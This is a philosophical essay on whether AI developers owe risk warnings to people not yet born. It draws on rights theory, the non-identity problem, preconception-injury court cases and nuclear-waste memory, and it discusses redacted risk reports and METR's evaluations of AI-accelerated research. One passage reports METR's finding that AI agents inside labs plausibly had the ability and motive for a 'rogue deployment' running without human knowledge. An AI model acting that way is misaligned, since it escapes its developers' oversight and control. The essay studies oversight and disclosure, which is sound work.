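# Whether AI developers can owe risk disclosure to future generations

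## What would it mean to owe a warning to people not yet born?

Intergenerational justice is the branch of moral and political philosophy concerned with what people alive now owe to those who will live after them. Philosophers in the field have written a great deal about savings, natural resources and the decision to have children, but much less about information. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, know things about the risks of those models that outsiders cannot find out, and some of the risks may outlast the people who decided to take them. If one of those risks harms somebody born decades from now, did the company owe that person a warning?

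Nobody appears to have argued this question at length. The closest material is in general philosophy about future people, tort law on injuries to children caused by events before their conception, and half a century of work by nuclear agencies on how to warn future people about buried waste. Arguments from those fields need adapting before they apply to AI, and some may not carry over.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent imbalance of power between generations whose lives do not overlap, in which people alive now can harm the interests of remote future people, who cannot affect them in return. With information, the imbalance extends even to people born next year, because they cannot request a document before they exist, and the developer may have deleted it by the time they can.

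### What a frontier developer knows

A developer learns about a model largely through evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or tends to do under stated conditions. It publishes a system card with the model, summarising the evaluations and the safeguards. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September. In the executive summary, Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. It reports that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, from a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as "low", and refers readers to a Risk Report of August 2026 for the reasoning.

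Those are verdicts, and an accurate verdict can still leave out most of what its author knows. The verdict about pace is a good test of this, because outsiders later got an unusually close look at the evidence. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but cautioned that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI.

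This does not refute the card, because METR's estimate is for a later date and measures the whole speed-up, while the card's verdict covers only the part due to AI. METR's estimate also draws on models that the public could not examine. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR said its own figure was higher because it included the unreleased models.

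The Risk Report better illustrates what a summary can lose, because Anthropic wrote a public version and a private one. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) compares the two. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. The public wording doesn't contradict the private wording, but a reader of the public version could not tell how close to two the company thought the speed-up was. METR's researchers read the private version, and in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) they agreed that catastrophic risk from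 the models of mid-July was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the researchers could share their broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. The second concern is about an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information, and a company cannot dismiss it just because secrecy also suits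 its business.

The same concern applies to other developers, though Anthropic has perhaps let outsiders see more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes a study that needed access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. An outsider with only the published cards would have struggled to establish that.

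More data would not always close the gap, though. In informal polls, staff estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, since staff gave them with little effort and one person's gain does not translate into the same gain for a company. Somebody who found the answers in an archive without METR's comment could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Sometimes the rule for interpreting the data is missing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes many results from the biology trials in a later Anthropic card, but complains that he still cannot tell what higher number would have triggered the next threshold.

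### Owing something to someone

Developers hold information that might matter to people later. Whether they owe it to those people is a separate question, which depends on whether they have a directed duty to share it. A directed duty is owed to someone in particular, and breaching it wrongs that person.

Suppose Ana promises Ben that she will look after his daughter on Saturday. The promise concerns the daughter, but Ana made it to Ben. He can release Ana from it beforehand, and if she doesn't turn up, he can complain that she broke her word to him. The daughter may also have a grievance, but it would have to rest on something other than the promise.

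A law that required AI developers to file safety reports for the sake of future citizens could work like Ana's promise. A developer that filed nothing would break a duty *about* those citizens, but it would owe that duty only to the regulator or to today's public. This matters because someone whom a company has wronged can expect an answer from it, perhaps an apology or compensation, and the company cannot settle her complaint by doing good elsewhere. If a company's only duty is to make the future better on the whole, it might still meet that duty if it withholds a warning but pays for a vaccine programme. If it owed the warning to her, the vaccine programme would not make up for withholding it.

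People who plan for buried radioactive waste already talk as though they had responsibilities for people not yet born. Calla, Guinchard and colleagues (2023), who studied the management of such waste in France, describe planners sending information and warnings to recipients who do not yet exist but for whom the planners are already responsible. This is evidence that serious institutions can organise themselves around future people, but it does not settle whether the planners owe those people anything or only have a job that concerns them.

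### Warnings, disclosures and records

"Telling the future" covers several different acts, and a developer could do one of them well while neglecting the others.

Warning people means telling them, or someone who can act for them, about a danger they face, early and plainly enough for something to be done about it. Disclosing information means making it available outside the organisation that holds it, whether or not anyone is in danger. Recording information means keeping it in a form that someone can read later, though it may go unread for a century.

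METR's November report warned the public about the pace of development while most of the best evidence stayed undisclosed. A company that posted a million lines of test logs without comment would disclose a great deal but probably warn nobody. If it sealed the same logs in a vault, it would have a record, but it would not have disclosed anything or warned anyone until somebody opened the vault.

Nuclear agencies want warnings to serve more than one purpose. *Analysis of the Needs for Long Term Memory and Knowledge Preservation* (Dumont, Wisbey and colleagues, 2017) gives, as the first motive for preserving the memory of a waste repository, keeping later people from interfering with it unknowingly. A short message such as "There is something dangerous here, do not dig" might be enough for that, if people still understood it. The International Atomic Energy Agency asks for more in a passage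 quoted in *Specifying the Concept of Future Generations* (Kermisch, 2015). It wants operators to pass on information about a facility and its contents so that future people can make their own decisions about it. An engineer who has to decide whether to retrieve the waste needs those records, because "do not dig" doesn't help her decide.

The same split applies reasonably well to AI. A person may need only a one-sentence warning to stay away from a dangerous system, but she would need something much closer to the full test results to repair a system built on an old model, or to judge whether the original developer behaved responsibly.

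### Close and remote generations

"Future generations" also needs subdividing, since the phrase covers both a child born next year and a person living in the year 10,000. Kermisch complains that the nuclear industry uses the phrase constantly, generally without defining it. She proposes to distinguish "close" generations, who still remember the waste and where it lies, from "remote" generations, who have lost that memory.

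She reaches the distinction by comparing three ways of handling high-level waste: storing it in surface buildings, sealing it deep underground, and placing it underground with the tunnels left open so that people can retrieve it. Surface storage and open tunnels let later people monitor the waste or choose a different solution, but only if they know it is there. Once people have forgotten the waste, a sealed repository is the best option. High-level waste stays harmful for 100,000 to 1,000,000 years. Kermisch adopts the French nuclear safety authority's estimate that the memory of a repository will last at least about 500 years. On those numbers, nearly everyone the waste could hurt is remote.

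For AI, the line between close and remote future generations needs to be drawn differently. Kermisch uses "future generations" for people who live after everyone now alive has died. That excludes a child born next year, who could still be in school when a model released today affects them. It makes more sense here to call future generations close if their lives will overlap with those of people now alive, and remote if they will not. The close group then includes the child born next year and nearly everyone born in the middle decades of this century.

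This adapts Kermisch's terms, but her point about memory still matters. She assumes that as long as people remember the waste, they also know where it is and how to manage it. That assumption looks doubtful for AI models. People could use the descendants of a 2026 model every day without knowing what its developer found when testing it. Though born close to 2026, they would be in much the same position as Kermisch's remote generations, who have forgotten the waste, except that the public never knew the test results in the first place.

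### The woman born in 2040

A hypothetical case brings these distinctions together. In 2026 a frontier developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run. One of its evaluations has produced a worrying result. The developer publishes an accurate but incomplete summary and keeps the full results private. Other people copy the model, modify it and build on their modifications. In 2065 a system descended from that model harms a woman born in 2040.

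Because the weights are open, the developer cannot recall the model. A carmaker that discovers a fault can write to the owners of its cars, but this developer has no list of everyone who holds a copy or will later get one from someone else. It has to publish whatever it wants later users to know, or leave it somewhere they can find it. Somebody who was 30 and working at the developer in 2026 would be 69 in 2065 and might well remember the evaluation. The woman is therefore in the close group, and her case avoids some of the harder puzzles about people thousands of years away.

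The same system could harm a man who was five in 2026 in the same way and on the same day as it harms her. He existed when the developer chose to keep the results private, so the company could have owed him something even without a theory of obligations to future people. If it owed him a warning but owed her none, the reason must be that she did not yet exist. That may be a real difference between them, or it may be irrelevant, with the serious obstacles in both cases being the 39 years between the decision and the harm and the many other people who altered the model in that time.

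The case leaves open whether anyone holding the full results could have prevented the harm, and that affects what she can complain about. If the results pointed to the fault, the developer's silence may have deprived her of a chance to avoid the harm. If they were ambiguous, as much of the evidence METR saw at Anthropic was, she may have lost only the chance to understand what happened to her.

Can a woman born 14 years after a company made its decision have a claim against it, given that a different decision might have led to different people being born? If so, is she owed protection from the harm, a warning in time to avoid it, or the evidence itself? Suppose the company had archived the full results and a law had required it to keep them for 39 years. If somebody had opened the archive in 2050, she might still have been warned in time. If nobody opened it until 2066, she could at most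 learn what the company had known, and she would have to decide whether that was what it owed her.

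## Can someone who does not yet exist be owed anything?

The woman born in 2040 did not exist in 2026, when the developer decided to keep its full test results private. Some philosophers think this alone shows that the company owed her nothing. Richard De George wrote in 1981 that future generations do not exist now and "cannot now, therefore, be the present bearer or subject of anything, including rights". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which quotes him, cites Ruth Macklin, Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek for much the same point.

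The argument casts doubt on any directed duty to her, because directed duties usually come paired with rights. If Ana owes Ben a Saturday of childcare, Ben has a right to it. A right cannot exist without someone to hold it, and in 2026 she does not yet exist.

The usual reply is that all of this is true, but she will exist later and will have rights then, which will depend on the interests she has then. The company's actions in 2026 can damage those interests. If damaging someone's interests badly enough violates her rights, the company can do something in 2026 that violates a right she holds in 2065. De George's conclusion would follow only if a right had to exist at the time of an act to count against it, and he would need a separate argument for that. Ernest Partridge suggests that future people already have rights, but the reply doesn't depend on that stronger claim.

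This is still slightly odd, because the company makes its decision before she holds the right. But delayed harms often work like this. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who did most to define the problems of how to treat future people, mentions a landowner who sets a man-trap that maims a five-year-old ten years later. The landowner can hardly defend himself by pointing out that the child had not been born when he set the trap.

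The encyclopedia rejects the related objection that anyone who gives future people rights must also give them a right to be born. It argues that nobody has a right to exist as such, and that preventing someone's existence does not harm her. On this view, the company's duty to the woman depends on her coming into existence. If her parents never meet, the company has not wronged her by keeping quiet, however careless it was.

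### Glass in the undergrowth

So far this shows at most that a company can injure someone who isn't born yet, and failing to warn her may be a different matter. Another of Parfit's examples is also about injury. A man leaves some broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. If he had buried the glass safely, the same child would have walked through the wood unharmed. Parfit concludes that the man harmed her, and he doesn't think it matters that she was born long afterwards. (Because the same child is born either way, the example avoids the non-identity problem, the difficulty that a choice cannot make people worse off if they would never have existed without it.)

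Suppose the man could also put up a warning sign. As long as he can still pick up the glass, a sign is a poor substitute, because it leaves other people to avoid the glass themselves, and a small child may not be able to read the warning. But if the glass has scattered too widely for him to collect, putting up the sign is all he can still do for her. A developer that has released an open-weight model is in roughly the same position.

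Thinking about the sign also helps to separate a complaint about dropping the bottle from a complaint about failing to warn. Suppose the man wasn't careless. The bottle fell through a hole in his rucksack, which he had no reason to check, and he found the hole when he got home. The child can't fairly blame him for dropping the bottle, but she can blame him if he knows roughly where it fell and never tells anyone. So a duty to warn can arise without any earlier wrong, and it can begin after the act that created the danger. A developer that tested a model properly before release and discovered a fault two years later would be in a similar position.

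It would be decent of a stranger who merely noticed the glass to put up a sign, and perhaps wrong not to, but the child seems to have a weaker claim on her than on the man whose bottle it was. For AI, the stranger might be a company that finds the fault in a competitor's model.

Signs are also less reliable than burial, because a sign has to survive and somebody has to read it and take notice. The man could do everything anyone could reasonably ask of him and the child could still cut her foot, so he can owe her at most a decent attempt. It is also harder to show that his silence hurt her. If any sign he could have made would have rotted within thirty years, a child who comes along after a hundred years is no worse off without one, unless he could have arranged for somebody to maintain it. A child who comes along after ten years may well be worse off. Distance in time matters here only because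 it affects what a warning could have achieved.

### Demanding a duty and waiving it

Philosophers also disagree about what it means to have a right, and on one of the two main accounts, the will theory, the reply to De George does not help people in the distant future. According to this theory, which H. L. A. Hart and Hillel Steiner defend, to have a right is to control somebody else's duty. The holder can insist on the duty or waive it. Ben has a right against Ana because he can release her from her promise. According to the interest theory, which Joseph Raz and Matthew Kramer defend, a right protects some interest of its holder, who may have the right even if she can never demand or waive anything.

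Nobody living in the year 3000 can demand that a developer in 2026 publish a test result, or excuse it from doing so. Proponents of the will theory of rights therefore conclude that remote generations have no rights against people alive now. They also conclude, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that considerations of justice do not apply between people whose lives never overlap. Proponents of the interest theory can disagree, because people in 3000 will have interests that a developer might damage.

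The woman born in 2040 is much better placed. If the developer is still in business in 2060, she can, at the age of 20, demand the test results from it or tell it she doesn't want them. A will theorist has no reason to deny her a right from then on. If the company has gone bankrupt by then, neither a will theorist nor an interest theorist would have anyone to hold to the duty.

The will theory has difficulty with the period before she can write. Suppose the company deletes the results in 2035. Nobody in 2035 has the power to insist, as the holder of the right, that it keep them for her. On a strict version of the theory, then, the deletion violates no right of hers, and by 2060 she has nothing left to demand. A company could therefore avoid her demands by deleting everything before she is born.

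A will theorist could try to avoid this strange result by borrowing the reply to De George and saying that the deletion violates the right she will have in 2060 by making it impossible to satisfy. This seems correct, but the theory then loses some of what made it distinctive, because she had no control over the company's duty at the only time the company could have complied.

Small children are also a problem for the will theory. The man who was five in 2026 could not have demanded or waived anything that year either, but few people would conclude that the company could do what it liked to him. If a parent can exercise a child's rights until the child grows up, someone could presumably do the same for a person not yet born. A strict will theorist might answer that the right then belongs to the parent, but that answer is uncomfortable because the child is the one who gets hurt.

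The interest theory handles both of them better. Its own weakness is that people have many interests, most of which don't put anyone under a duty. An interest in avoiding serious injury plainly can create a duty, but it is less obvious that an interest in being told something is strong enough to do so, and that claim needs its own defence.

### Not knowing who they are

An AI developer in 2026 doesn't know the name or country of any particular future person, or whether that person will exist. Some philosophers think rights must refer to specific individuals, which would exclude future people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that some rights, such as a right to subsistence, belong to people because they are human. An official who drains a region's only aquifer could violate that right without knowing who will go thirsty.

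The same answer works at least as well for warnings. A manufacturer that prints "keep away from children" on bleach doesn't know the children the warning is meant to protect. Similarly, no one would conclude that a developer owes nothing to the people who downloaded its open-weight model this week just because they are strangers. Warnings are usually meant for anyone in a certain situation, so they are among the easier things to owe to strangers.

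Developers can't tell what future people will already know or what kind of system they will be using, so it is hard to decide what a warning should contain. A message that would be ample for an engineer in 2026 might mean nothing to them. This makes the duty harder to carry out well, but it doesn't mean there is no one to whom developers might owe it.

Someone who finds none of these replies convincing can still appeal to a duty owed to no one in particular. On what philosophers call an impersonal view, a person can have reason to make the future go better whoever lives in it, and the value of doing so does not depend only on how it affects particular people's interests. According to the encyclopedia, many theorists think a plausible account of intergenerational ethics must be at least partly impersonal. On such a view, a developer that left later people ignorant of a serious danger would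 be acting wrongly even though it wronged none of them.

This fallback survives De George's objection, the will theory and the problem of identification, because none of them applies to a duty without a corresponding right. But it leaves the woman in 2065 without a complaint of her own. She could say that the company had behaved badly, as any historian could, but not that it had failed *her*. The fallback may still be worth having for remote generations, especially to anyone drawn to the will theory. But it seems unnecessary to give up so early on a right for a woman who will be alive at the same time as some of the people who tested the model.

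### The hospital in Illinois

Courts cannot fall back in this way as easily. In negligence, the law of careless injury, a claimant has traditionally had to show that the defendant breached a duty owed to her, not just to someone else. Moran (1977), in the Illinois Supreme Court judgment *Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital*, quotes the old maxim that "negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do". When children began to sue over mistakes doctors had made before the children were conceived, judges had to decide whether a doctor could owe a duty to someone who did not yet exist.

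In October 1965, when Leah Ann Renslow's mother was 13, a hospital twice gave her Rh-positive blood when her own was Rh-negative, according to the complaint. The transfusions sensitised her blood, meaning her immune system would attack Rh-positive blood cells, including those of a baby she might carry. She learned that something had gone wrong only in December 1973, from a routine test during her pregnancy. Leah was born the following March, early and jaundiced, and doctors had to replace her blood completely. The complaint alleged permanent damage to her brain, nervous system and other organs. It also alleged that the hospital and its laboratory director had discovered their mistake and never told Leah's mother or her family.

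No court had yet tested these allegations. The trial judge had dismissed Leah's claim because she had not been conceived at the time of the transfusions. The Supreme Court had to decide only whether such a claim could go ahead, and it ruled by four votes to three that it could.

Moran granted that Leah had been "in no sense a separate entity" in 1965, which is more or less De George's premise. He wrote that her lawyers were in essence asking for "a contingent prospective duty to a child not yet conceived", and he was willing to recognise one. His main argument was that a hospital can be liable to a child for a careless transfusion given to a patient it did not know was already pregnant, so it would be illogical to refuse a claim over the same conduct just because the child was conceived afterwards. He also relied on an established Illinois rule that a duty may exist to someone foreseeably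 harmed "though he be unknown and remote in time and place", which deals with the identification problem in law.

Moran's reasoning closely resembles the philosophers' reply. The duty he describes is contingent on the child's coming to exist, and it concerns rights she will have when she does. But his judgment supports the reply less strongly than it may appear to. Only two other justices joined his opinion, and Justice Dooley supplied the fourth vote in a separate opinion. Moran also adopted the view that "duty" in law is a label for the policy reasons that lead judges to protect a particular claimant. A court that uses the word this way can recognise a duty to an unconceived child because doing so seems sensible, without deciding what rights are.

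The defendants' strongest argument concerned where liability would end. They imagined a nuclear accident that damaged people's genes, with generation after generation of descendants suing the same defendant. Moran answered that Leah was not a remote descendant and that her kind of injury would not perpetuate itself. He was confident that judges would draw rational distinctions in harder cases. Chief Justice Ward, dissenting, called this assurance "simply a placebo". Justice Underwood, who also dissented, had great difficulty with the idea of a duty to someone not yet conceived, particularly when it might allow a lawsuit 50 or 60 years after the careless act (the woman harmed in 2065 would be suing after 39 years).

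### The refusals in New York

Four years later, New York's highest court rejected a similar claim in *Albala v. City of New York* (1981). Doctors at Bellevue Hospital had perforated Ruth Albala's uterus during an abortion in December 1971. She sued and settled for $175,000. Meanwhile, in 1975, she had conceived a son, Jeffrey. He was born with brain damage, and a second lawsuit alleged that the perforation had caused it.

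Judge Sol Wachtler, writing for the majority, didn't dispute that the doctors could have foreseen another pregnancy, but he denied that foreseeability was enough to create a duty. He did not argue that Jeffrey's nonexistence in 1971 meant he could have no rights, and he accepted that, on the facts alleged, Jeffrey would in all likelihood have been healthy if the doctors had been careful. But he could see no principled way to limit liability. If Jeffrey could sue his mother's doctors, a child might also be able to sue a careless driver who had injured the mother's uterus in a collision years before. Wachtler also feared that doctors would advise patients against life-saving treatments that carried some risk to children they might have later.

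Judge Fuchsberg, the only dissenter in *Albala v. City of New York*, thought that the legislature should deal with worries about "defensive medicine", and that such dire predictions rarely came true anyway. He was in favour of defensive medicine if it meant more careful medicine.

Ten years later, in *Enright v. Eli Lilly* (1991), the same court heard a case closer to the succession of generations that the Illinois defendants had raised. Between 1947 and 1971, about 300 manufacturers produced DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to millions of pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Karen Enright's grandmother took it while pregnant with Karen's mother, Patricia. According to the complaint, exposure in the womb left Patricia with an abnormal reproductive system. After several miscarriages, she gave birth to Karen prematurely in 1981, and Karen had cerebral palsy.

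The court let Patricia's claim stand and rejected Karen's. Wachtler, by now Chief Judge, wrote that the effects of DES might "extend for generations" and that the court had to keep liability "within manageable limits". He limited claims to people who had taken the drug or been exposed to it in the womb. He thought their lawsuits gave manufacturers enough reason to be careful, and he worried that going further would discourage research or keep useful drugs off the market. He wrote that these dangers were greater where the court was asked to recognise "a legal duty toward generations not yet conceived".

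The evidence for that last worry seems thin. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that a lawyer for Eli Lilly and others had told the court that some drug makers had already pulled back for fear of litigation, but he was not a neutral source. New York has nonetheless kept the rule. New York Appellate Digest's *In New York There Are No Causes of Action for "Preconception Negligence"* (2022) reports that an appeals court rejected such a claim that year for a baby born with spina bifida. The mother blamed an epilepsy drug she had been taking before she knew she was pregnant.

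### Failing to warn

*Renslow* offers limited guidance on disclosure by AI developers because it did not decide whether the hospital's silence was a separate wrong. The hospital allegedly withheld information that mattered to a future child, as an AI developer might, but Moran mentions this only when he sets out the facts. The transfusions were enough for the claim to proceed, so he did not need to rule on the silence.

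Moran's reasoning could probably extend to a failure to disclose. If the hospital had given the transfusions without fault and discovered the mismatch only later, it would presumably still have owed the girl the news. The news would have been useful because, as Moran noted, doctors could reduce or sometimes entirely prevent harm to a child before birth. Moran recognised a right to be born free from injuries "foreseeably caused by a breach of duty to the child's mother", and failing to tell the mother looks like a breach of that kind.

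On this account, the hospital can warn the mother instead of the unborn child. She is alive and has every reason to act on the warning, and the child benefits. This is a practical way to warn close generations, but it requires someone like the mother. An AI developer in 2026 has no obvious equivalent for the woman born in 2040. It could tell a regulator or the people now building on its model, but neither can be expected to look after her interests as her mother would.

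Two older New York cases also depend on what someone told a parent. In *Piper v. Hoard* (1887), as Justice Dooley describes it in his *Renslow* opinion, a woman was induced to marry by a fraud committed before her daughter was conceived. If the story she was told had been true, the daughter would have been the sole owner of a property, and the court allowed the daughter to sue for part of it. In *Park v. Chessin*, which Wachtler discusses in *Albala*, a doctor told a couple who had lost a baby to kidney disease that the chance of a second child having it was "practically nil". The second child had it and died before she was three. The claim brought on her behalf alleged that without the negligence she would never have been conceived, or the pregnancy would have been terminated. The court refused the claim, holding that the law could not compare an impaired life with no life at all. So a false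 statement to a parent can give a child conceived later a claim, but the claim may fail if the truth would have meant that the child was never born.

*Enright* is the judgment that bears most directly on warnings, because Karen's lawyers based her claim on the manufacturers' failure to give one. A footnote in *Albala* had seemed to allow such a claim. Product liability rules can make a manufacturer pay for a dangerous product without proof of carelessness, and Wachtler had written in that footnote that under these rules a manufacturer who failed to give adequate notice of foreseeable hazards was liable to everyone affected. In 1991 he largely ruled out such claims. Because a failure to warn depends on what manufacturers knew, "or with adequate testing should have known", he decided that Karen's claim was effectively a negligence claim, so the *Albala* rule applied.

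Although Karen lost, the standard he described is useful for AI. If a developer had to disclose only the dangers it actually knew about, it could reduce its obligations by running fewer tests.

Her defeat does not mean that the woman in 2065 would lose for the same reason. Wachtler stressed that neither Jeffrey nor Karen had been exposed to the defendants' product or conduct. Each was injured because their mother had been injured first. The AI system harms the woman directly, just as the glass cuts the child. Dooley cited lawsuits over products that had injured people 12, 13 and 22 years after their manufacture. He also quoted a federal court's point that, if conduct before conception could never count, an infant hurt by a defective food product made before the infant was conceived would have no remedy. A judge in such a case seems unlikely to care whether a ten-year-old claimant had been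 conceived when the product left the factory. The woman would have other problems, because strangers would have been altering the model for 39 years and a court might not treat freely copied parameters as a product.

The fear of unlimited liability is also a weaker reason to refuse a warning than to refuse compensation. One sign serves every child who comes through the wood, so although somebody has to maintain it, the cost doesn't grow with each child as damages do. A company might still worry about having to publish every doubtful result. Wachtler said in *Albala* that the law cannot provide a remedy for every injury, but a court that withholds damages for that reason hasn't shown that the defendant owed the injured person nothing.

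Damages would in any case come too late to warn anyone. A court could instead order a company to publish or preserve its results before the harm occurred, but only if someone asked it to, and the woman cannot ask before 2040. As Dooley pointed out, Illinois courts could already appoint a guardian in property disputes to protect the interests of people "not in being", so that an heir who might not be born for years had a living person to argue for her.

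## Does it matter that today's choices change who will be born?

If the man in the wood had buried his broken glass, the same child would still have walked there a hundred years later and would not have been hurt. But the woman born in 2040 would probably not exist if the developer had never released its model, so the company could answer her complaint by saying that she owes her existence to the release.

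This is the non-identity problem, and Parfit's version starts from biology. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm. If her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Even a split-second delay would probably have let a different sperm fertilise the egg, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. Small changes in people's lives therefore change who is born, and large policies make a great many of them. Parfit asked how many people could truly claim that they would have been born "even if railways and motor cars had never been invented". The European Commission estimated in 2014 that Erasmus, the European Union's student exchange programme, may have led to more than a million births. Most of those children would very likely not have existed if neither parent had taken part, according to the same encyclopedia entry.

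On the usual understanding, an act harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. *On Axel Gosseries's What Is Intergenerational Justice?* (Unruh 2024) recounts Parfit's example of a community that chooses a risky energy policy. People live somewhat better for two centuries, and then a catastrophe kills and injures thousands. Under the safer policy, different couples would have met and had different children, so the victims would never have existed. If their lives were worth living, the policy didn't make them worse off. Many people also think that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for somebody. Together, these claims seem to imply that the community did nothing wrong, which hardly anyone believes.

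The woman's case fits this pattern. Her parents were probably already alive in 2026. Her existence would depend on the release if it had sent one of them to a different city for work, or just kept one of them at a desk for an extra minute on the evening they conceived her. If her life was good until 2065 and is still worth living after the injury, she can't say that the release left her worse off.

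How many future people would not have existed without a given choice is partly a factual question. Filippo Magni has argued that a present choice could plausibly have changed the identity of everyone alive only in the very remote future. Axel Gosseries (2023), in *On Partial Non-identity Cases, Teaching Frugality and Philosophy's Performativity*, suspects that the problem is more extensive than that and suggests that actuarial science might help to settle the question. If only a few hundred people downloaded an AI model, most of the people born in 2040 might be the same as they would have been without it, though this might change for later births. If a model changed how millions of people worked, most of them probably would not be the same.

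The man who was five in 2026 doesn't have this difficulty, because he can compare his injury with the life he would have had without the release. It seems odd that only he can complain.

Parfit thought the difference shouldn't affect what anyone ought to do. He imagined two medical programmes, with money for only one. One would test pregnant women for a condition and treat the fetus. The other would test women before they conceived and tell those with the condition to wait two months. Each would prevent the same handicap in about as many children, but only the first would make any particular child better off. Parfit judged them equally worthwhile. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* (2020) quotes a passage in which he even asked whether people discussing policy should ignore the point about identity. But ignoring it wouldn't explain what the woman's complaint is.

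### What she could still complain about

Some philosophers hold that a choice that leads to people having bad lives is not wrong if those people would not otherwise have existed and their lives are still worth living. Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that accepting this implausible conclusion is more satisfactory than rejecting any of the premises behind it. He attributes the contrary intuition to habit. When someone's life goes badly, somebody has usually made it worse, so people assume this even when nobody has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes this explanation, because philosophers who have kept the distinction between a bad life and a life made worse firmly in mind since Parfit still think such choices are wrong.

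David Heyd also accepts the conclusion, but he makes it less troubling by noting that a choice that determines who is born usually hurts other people too, and that this harm can make it wrong. If a woman buries glass in a wood before conceiving a child, her child may owe his existence to the timing, but she could still wrong a neighbour's child, whose existence didn't depend on it. On this view, the release could be wrong because it harmed the man who was five at the time.

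That leaves the woman relying on someone else's complaint. Gosseries objects to this kind of derivation by imagining a society with two racial groups, in which people have duties towards the second group only because they have duties towards the first. Even if the second group always got what it needed, the theory would not explain why anyone owed that group's members anything.

Another response is to redefine harm. On a threshold account, roughly, an act harms someone if it leaves her below some decent minimum, even if she would not otherwise have existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political philosopher Simon Caney treats human rights similarly, as minimum protections that don't depend on a comparison with another possible life. If the system leaves the woman paralysed, the release has probably harmed her in this sense.

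On a threshold view, an act harms someone only if it leaves her below a certain level of well-being. If an AI system empties a woman's savings account but she still lives comfortably, its release has not harmed her. This is hard to accept, since a thief who takes a new convertible from a rich man's garage obviously harms him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore suggests counting an act as harmful if it either leaves someone below the threshold or makes her worse off than she would have been. The theft then counts as harm, but the release still doesn't harm the woman, because she would not have existed without it. If the system emptied the rich man's account as well, the release would have harmed him and not her.

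As a partial fix, Unruh proposes that the threshold can measure benefits as well as harms, so that a policy may be unjust because it distributes benefits unfairly among people who all have enough. The woman could then say that she got less than a fair share, even though nobody had harmed her. But threshold accounts help less with warnings, because not knowing a test result doesn't normally put anyone below a decent minimum. Not knowing matters because of the injury that follows, unless being informed is itself part of the minimum.

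An argument based on rights may work better, because one can violate someone's right without making her worse off. The philosopher James Woodward gives the example of an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and everyone aboard dies. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still violated his right not to suffer discrimination. In the same way, a company could violate the woman's right to a warning even if its conduct had, by a series of accidents, led to her birth.

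Parfit replied that a person who doesn't regret a choice may in effect have waived the right it violated. Similarly, a surgeon can operate on an unconscious patient because anyone would assume the patient wants to live. David Velleman denies that being glad to be born waives anything. Even if Parfit is right, a waiver presumably covers only what the woman's existence required. The patient's presumed consent to the operation doesn't allow the surgeon to keep quiet about a swab he left inside. So the woman might have waived her objection to the release but not to the company's silence, unless the company can show that her existence depended on the silence too.

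Disclosing a risk may itself change who is born. If the company had published the full results in 2026, regulators might have restricted the model and thousands of engineers might have spent the summer repairing it. That would also have changed who met whom, and so which children were later born. The more people respond to an early warning, the more likely it is that the people it would have protected are never born and others are born instead. *Park v. Chessin* is the extreme case, because the child would never have been born if the parents had been told the truth about a kidney disease. In *Renslow*, by contrast, news that reached the mother during her pregnancy could have helped the child she was already carrying.

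Another worry is that appealing to rights condemns too many people. Gregory Kavka described a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave for $50,000. The child has a life worth living and would not have existed without the contract, but the couple plainly seem to have violated its rights. Another couple might be slaves themselves, with no way to escape. Any child of theirs will also be born a slave, but few people would blame them for having one. If there is a right not to be born a slave, both couples seem to have violated it.

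One suggestion is that the first couple, unlike the second, exploit their child. A developer that won customers by imposing risks on later people looks more like the first couple. The exploitation account wouldn't cover a university group that released a dangerous model for free, although the group's silence about the risks might be just as bad.

Contractualists try another way of explaining the wrong without appealing to harm. They ask what could be justified to the people affected. *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice* (Cormack 2019) starts from the idea that principles of justice should be justifiable to everyone who will be subject to them, including future generations. Like Rahul Kumar, Cormack defends the claim that we can wrong future people without harming them. A rule that let developers hide known faults in models they couldn't recall would be hard to justify to the woman.

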